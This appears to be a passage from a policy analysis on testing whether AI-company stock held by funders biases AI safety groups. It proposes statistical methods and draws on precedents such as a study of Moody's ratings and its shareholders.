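METR has tightened its donation rules since March 2026 and now discloses more than the standard checklist requires. It may have been responding to criticism, but the timing fits equally well with its deeper access to the companies, which would have called for stricter rules even if Bass and Gyges had written nothing.

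Public First Action has not announced that it will name its hidden donors. No safety group appears to have dropped a major funder because of AI-linked assets, or to have published a list of its donors who own them.

Some of the field's defenders, such as the Midas Project, have instead investigated their accusers' finances. This helps anyone deciding how far to trust the accusers, and it may have embarrassed a few of them. But it doesn't resolve the safety groups' conflicts of interest, and a skeptical legislator could reasonably end up trusting neither side.

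## What evidence would show that holdings changed a group's positions

No published study seems to have tested whether AI-company stock changed what a safety group said. Researchers have run similar tests on a credit rating agency, university energy centers and nonprofits that comment on US regulations. The strongest found that ownership probably shifted an evaluator's judgments, but by too little to detect in any single case. The same methods would work on safety groups, but the field is so small that they could easily miss a modest effect.

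### How much a few criticisms should count

Suppose a group that the stock has compromised would criticize Anthropic in 30 percent of disputes, and a free group would do so in 60 percent. A reader starts with a 50 percent suspicion that a certain group is compromised, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each criticism then multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half:

odds after three criticisms = 1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.6)³ = 1 to 8

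That is a suspicion of about 11 percent. If the group stayed quiet in all three disputes instead, the same reasoning would raise it to 84 percent. This version of the charge is testable because the group's behavior could greatly raise or lower the suspicion.

Suppose a critic believes that compromised groups stage criticism to look independent, and therefore criticize Anthropic in 55 percent of disputes. Three criticisms lower the critic's suspicion only to about 44 percent, and three silences raise it only to 59 percent. It would take 24 criticisms in a row to lower it to 11 percent. The theory could still be true, but a group's public statements can hardly confirm or refute it. A critic who holds this theory needs other evidence, such as internal emails, and shouldn't treat a group's silence as proof.

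The calculation also assumes that the disputes are independent. Three criticisms of the same draft bill are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and one criticism lowers the suspicion only to 33 percent. Nobody has measured the 30 and 60 percent figures, either. The argument would be much easier to check if critics wrote down their own percentages before the next dispute.

### Anthropic against its rivals

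The easiest test is to compare how often a group criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI for the same conduct. This requires a list of incidents at each company, matched by kind and severity, and a record of everything the group said about them. The people who match the incidents should not know which groups have funders who hold AI-company stock.

Groups can also have ties to the rival, or ties that give them a reason to criticize it. Bak-Coleman points out that in April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and that in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still has that stake, a harsh report by Goodfire on OpenAI would be hard to interpret.

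It can also be unclear what hurts a company. On November 30 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Judging by the share price, a researcher who had counted every call for delay as against Anthropic's interest would have been wrong that morning. One price move isn't much evidence, but it is a reason to classify each position before looking at who took it.

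Even a clear result could come from friendship or honest belief instead of the stock.

### Groups with and without exposed funders

Another approach is to compare groups that depend heavily on exposed funders with groups that don't. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp did this for energy research in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022). They studied 26 centers and used a program called VADER to score more than a million sentences by how positive they were. Centers that relied on fossil-fuel money wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and about as positively as the gas industry's own associations. Centers that relied less on that money were more positive about solar and hydro power than about gas.

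The study met a strong reply from Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*. Bordoff works at Columbia University's energy center, which the study had classed as fossil-funded, so he has an interest in the outcome. But readers can check most of what the reply says:

- VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, so a sentence expressing joy at getting rid of natural gas counts as favorable to gas. It rated 68 percent of 1,556 sentences from Columbia's center as positive. ChatGPT, asked about the attitude to gas in particular, rated 24 percent as positive.
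- About a third of those "sentences" were fragments of tables, footnotes and page headers.
- Many of the comparison centers study mainly climate change, while Columbia's also covers markets and geopolitics. They would write about gas differently whoever paid them.
- The less fossil-funded centers were more favorable to oil, which is the opposite of what one would expect if funding explained the results.

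This seriously weakens the study's main claim, though it doesn't show that the funding had no effect. A study of AI safety groups could easily make the same mistakes. A program like VADER might score "everyone would be safer if Anthropic stopped" as friendly to Anthropic, and a comparison of METR with PauseAI US would mostly measure the difference between an evaluator and a protest group. AI models would score statements better, but the best ones come from the companies the groups judge, so people should recheck a sample by hand.

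A selection effect could also produce the whole difference. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman 2023) found a clear correlation between think tanks' arms-industry funding and their policy advice on the war, but did not try to show that one caused the other. Arms companies may give to people who already favor sending weapons.

Sometimes no unexposed groups are left for comparison. *No such thing as a free donation?* looked at 45 leading foreign policy think tanks, all of which took money from companies or governments with an interest in nuclear weapons. The researchers therefore relied partly on interviews. They concluded that donors rarely press analysts to change their conclusions, and that the larger effect comes from which views get funded. AI safety could end up in the same position if Anthropic's staff donate widely after 2027. Recording what unexposed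 groups say now would make a later comparison possible.

Missing data can also bias the result. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?*, published by On Think Tanks, reports that 18 of the top 50 American think tanks disclose nothing about their funding. If the safety groups that disclose the least are also the most exposed to AI-company stock, a study that leaves them out would understate the effect of holdings on positions.

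A researcher could start with *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which draws on papers from 35 organizations, including METR, Redwood Research and MIRI. But technical papers seldom take a position on a company, so the researcher would also need testimony, press statements and reviews. The nearest funding study within AI, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), identified sponsors from papers' acknowledgments. It measured how other papers cite the sponsored work, not whether sponsors changed its conclusions.

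### How many statements a comparison needs

Suppose groups without exposed funders criticize Anthropic in 60 percent of the disputes they comment on, and exposed groups do so in 45 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of statements needed from each side is then roughly:

n = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

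The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. If the exposed groups criticized Anthropic in only 30 percent of disputes, about 40 statements per side would be enough to detect the difference. A large effect would therefore be fairly easy to find, and failing to find one would give critics some evidence that no effect that large exists. Smaller effects are more plausible, but detecting them would take more statements.

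The 170 statements also have to be independent, and statements from the same organization rarely are. If each organization made ten statements with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed would rise by a factor of 2.8, to 476 statements from about 48 organizations on each side. There are probably fewer than 48 unexposed groups that comment regularly on Anthropic. The four public disputes over bills from 2024 to 2026 are far too few to settle the question.

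### Before and after a dated change

Following groups over time helps to separate the effect of the stock from that of beliefs they already held, but a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay before the donation and called the evidence unclear afterward. The donation may explain the change, but other dentists may also have changed their minds in the same years.

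A method called difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among similar groups that had no new financial tie. In this invented example, the figures are the share of disputes in which each set of groups criticized Anthropic:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose main funder acquired stock | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Similar groups with no such funder | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
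| Difference between the changes | | | −20 points |

Criticism rose by 10 points among the other groups, perhaps because Anthropic behaved worse, and fell by 10 points among the exposed groups. The better estimate is therefore that the stock reduced criticism by 20 points, rather than the 10 points suggested by the exposed groups alone. If criticism had also fallen by 10 points among the other groups, the estimate would be zero. This method assumes that criticism would have changed equally in both sets of groups without the stock. Researchers can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the two sets moved together in earlier years.

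This comparison needs even more data because all four percentages are uncertain. Detecting a 15-percentage-point effect would take about 340 independent statements for each percentage, or roughly 1,350 in total.

Bertrand and colleagues used a related design, matching grants from companies' foundations to thousands of comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US regulators between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a nonprofit got a grant from a company's foundation, it was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as that company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation.

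As a check, the study also tested grants that arrived after the comments. These were not associated with a significant rise in similarity, which suggests that a lasting friendly relationship between donor and recipient was not the whole explanation.

The result on wording is weaker than it first looks because its standard error was 3.5 percent, so the estimate just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The paper also measured how negative each comment was and found no sign that grants brought the nonprofit's tone closer to the company's. It accepts that grants may buy changed comments or may pay for groups that already agreed with the company to speak up. Either way, the regulator hears from a seemingly independent group without knowing about the money.

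### Which dates could be used

None of the dates available for Anthropic's stock is ideal.

- Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in early 2025, but their philanthropy still gains from it, so it isn't obvious which way a grantee's incentive moved. Karnofsky joined Anthropic at about the same time, which could have had its own effect.
- Jumps in the valuation change the size of the incentive, and so do falls. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. If the stock matters, groups should become slightly tougher after such a drop, but few would revise their policies within nine days.
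- The listing has too much else around it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, prominent safety figures openly broke with the company in the run-up to it, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day. Criticism probably rose because of what Anthropic had done.
- The end of the lockup comes in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists up to 303 million shares on December 15 and again on January 5, then up to 353 million on January 19 and on February 2, with many more after the annual results. Hopeful grantees know these dates and may change their behavior in advance.

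The most useful evidence would come from a major funder selling its Anthropic stock. The sale would remove the financial interest but leave friendships and beliefs the same, so if one of the funder's grantees then became harsher on Anthropic, that would be good evidence that the stock had mattered. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, but FTX's grants had ended by then. A funder that decides to sell should tell researchers beforehand so they can record its grantees' positions.

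### Moody's and its shareholders

The closest precedent is a study of Moody's, which rates how likely companies are to repay their debts. Moody's became a listed company in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and the investment firm Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 percent of it. They also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compared Moody's ratings of 9,550 new bonds with those of a competitor, Standard & Poor's. Moody's rated bonds from the two shareholders' important holdings 0.467 notches higher, where a notch is one step on the rating scale. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's took 71 days longer. There was no such delay for upgrades.

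Several checks make this study persuasive. The ratings were more favorable when the shareholder owned more of the company and had held it for longer. Moody's had not favored the same companies before its own listing, so their quality is unlikely to explain the gap. The higher ratings also did not correspond to a lower expected risk of default, which they should have if Moody's simply had better information. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* compared the ratings of companies linked to Berkshire with an estimate of what they would have been without Moody's listing, and also found them inflated.

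Moody's told the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions." Rajgopal conceded that the study doesn't prove analysts deliberately changed ratings, but told Emory Business there was "a lot of statistical smoke."

This makes the softness charge more plausible. Moody's had a reputation to protect, used established methods and published its ratings in a market full of people who could check them, yet it still seems to have leaned toward its owners' investments. But the pressure on Moody's was stronger, because Berkshire owned part of the evaluator itself, while Moskovitz and Tuna own no part of any safety group. Moody's also tended to be lenient in general. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014), by the same researchers, found that its ratings became more favorable to its clients after the listing, especially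 where the conflict of interest was greater.

Copying the design would require a second evaluator in the role of Standard & Poor's. The UK AI Security Institute could fill it because it is government-funded and tests some of the same models as METR. If METR were consistently milder than the institute about Anthropic's models but not about OpenAI's, the difference would need an explanation. But the two would have to answer the same question about each model, and they might have only ten models a year in common, compared with the 9,550 bonds in the ratings study.

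### Whether warnings raise the share price

The alarm charge also includes the claim that warnings make Anthropic more valuable, which needs a separate test. A researcher could list major warnings by safety groups and measure how Anthropic's share price changed after each one.

The trouble is noise. The shares fell more than 10 percent on their second day during a wider sell-off of AI stocks, as reported in Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Suppose they typically move 5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, and that each warning adds 1.3 percent, which is roughly what $100 million of warnings would have to add to pay for themselves under the most generous assumptions. Detecting that would take about 116 separate warnings:

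n = (2.8 × 5 ÷ 1.3)² ≈ 116

Subtracting the movement of other AI stocks might reduce the noise to 3 percent, in which case about 42 warnings would be enough. That is feasible within a few years, though warnings often arrive with other news. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests whether daily news about several kinds of AI risk affects stock returns, and traces peaks in that news mainly to new laws and government policies. A study of warnings could likewise end up measuring the effect of such laws rather than of the warnings.

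### Grading with the names removed

A researcher could also take the evidence behind a set of evaluations, remove the names of the company, the evaluator and the funder, and ask independent experts what verdict the evidence supports. If exposed groups' published verdicts on Anthropic were consistently milder than the experts' verdicts, and their verdicts on OpenAI were not, the softness charge would have good support. This test is better than comparing tone because it allows for one company being safer than another.

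The experts may recognize the companies even with the names removed, since each company has its own vocabulary for its safety rules. The researcher should ask them to guess. If there are four companies and the experts name the right one much more than 25 percent of the time, removing the names did not hide the companies' identities. The experts would also need the evidence that companies redact, so Anthropic would have to agree to a test of whether its evaluators favor it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the same problem across technology research, where companies control the data that scientists need to study their products.

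A cheaper experiment would use invented cases. Staff at safety groups would read an account of a safety failure and rate how serious it was. The account would be the same for everyone except for the company's name, which would be chosen at random for each reader, so any consistent difference in ratings must come from the name. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two names would take about 63 readers per name. Readers could still be reacting to the name because of friendships or past experience with the company, so the researcher would need to run the same experiment at groups without exposed funders. The field is also so small that many participants would guess the purpose and answer accordingly.

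### Internal records

Drafts, emails and grant memos could show directly that a funder's interest changed a text or a grant. The strongest evidence would be a draft with a harsh finding about Anthropic, a message linking that finding to the funder's stock, and a published report without the finding.

Outsiders rarely get such records. One of the Moody's researchers told Forbes (2014), "We're not Congress, we can't subpoena emails." A dispute at the think tank New America shows why the records matter. In 2017 it dismissed Barry Lynn, whose program argued for tougher antitrust laws. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a major funder and reportedly opposed those positions, according to Public Affairs Council's *Do Big Donors Compromise Think Tanks?* (2017). New America said that no funder had suggested firing Lynn or threatened to withdraw money over the program's work, according to The Chronicle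 of Philanthropy's *After Think Tank Turmoil, Experts Weigh In*. Outsiders can't tell who is right from the timing alone.

Records can mislead too. A leaker may pick the worst email out of thousands, and an annoyed message from a donor proves little if the group published the criticism anyway. Clean records are also weak evidence of innocence, because people can apply pressure in conversation and writers can censor themselves before they draft anything. A fair search would cover every report from a fixed period, with an outside lawyer or auditor choosing what to read.

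### What should change a critic's mind

The two charges predict different results in nearly every test.

| Test | Softness charge | Alarm charge |
|---|---|---|
| Same conduct by Anthropic and a rival | Exposed groups criticize Anthropic less | Exposed groups sound alarmed about both and back rules that cost the rival more |
| Exposed groups and others doing similar work | Exposed groups are gentler on Anthropic | Exposed groups describe the same evidence as more dangerous |
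| Before and after exposure rises | Criticism of Anthropic falls, relative to other groups | Warnings about AI increase, relative to other groups |
| Grading with names removed | Published verdicts on Anthropic are milder than blind ones | Published verdicts are more alarming than blind ones |
| Internal records | Staff soften findings to protect the stock or please its owner | Staff exaggerate or back a rule in order to raise the stock's value |

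A finding of "no significant difference" should count against either charge only if the study could have detected the effect the critic claims, since a small study would miss a real effect. If two sets of 170 independent statements showed no gap, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. Someone who had claimed a 15-point effect should then drop the claim, though a 5-point effect would remain possible. The before-and-after comparison needs about 340 statements per cell for the same margin.

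The feedback loop that Bass and others describe requires both that exposure to the stock makes groups more alarmed and that their warnings raise the share price. The claim fails if unexposed groups became just as alarmed after the same events. It also fails if a study large enough to detect a useful rise in the share price after warnings finds none. Defenders of the groups should also say what evidence would change their minds. They could no longer reasonably call the stock harmless if exposed groups had moved in step with similar unexposed groups before their funder's stake grew, then became 15 points gentler on Anthropic than those groups.

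### Records that would make the tests possible

Funders would need to publish which AI companies they own stock in, what share of their assets each holding makes up, and the date of any large change. Broad ranges would be enough. Grantees should add when they learned of a holding, because stock that a group doesn't know about can't influence what it writes. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, wants Congress to make nonprofits that seek to influence policy disclose corporate and government donors above $10,000. That rule wouldn't cover the most relevant donors here, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic's employees, because they are individuals.

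Funders should also share records of the grants they refuse, at least confidentially with outside researchers. Each record would include the applicant's earlier statements about AI companies, the application's score and the decision. Without refusals, nobody can measure whether funders favor groups that are friendly to AI companies. If a funder renewed 90 percent of friendly groups and 70 percent of critical ones, researchers would need about 59 decisions on each type of group to detect the difference. If it renewed 85 percent of the critical ones, they would need about 680 on each, more than the field is likely to produce for years.

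The scores would allow an even better test. Groups that barely won a grant should be much like groups that barely missed one, so a later difference in how they treat Anthropic would probably come from the money. Making the same comparison among applicants to a funder that owns no AI stock would help show whether the stock mattered or whether any large grant has that effect.

Groups could commit to some positions before they know how those positions would affect a funder. For example, a group might publish a rule that it will publicly criticize any developer that weakens a safety commitment without explanation, and name the people who will decide whether a developer has done so. Evaluators could set the threshold for each verdict before they learn which company they will assess. They could also give an outside party a dated draft before a funder or company sees it, and later publish the changes.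 METR already says what it changed after Anthropic commented on one review, but a deposited draft would let readers check that account.
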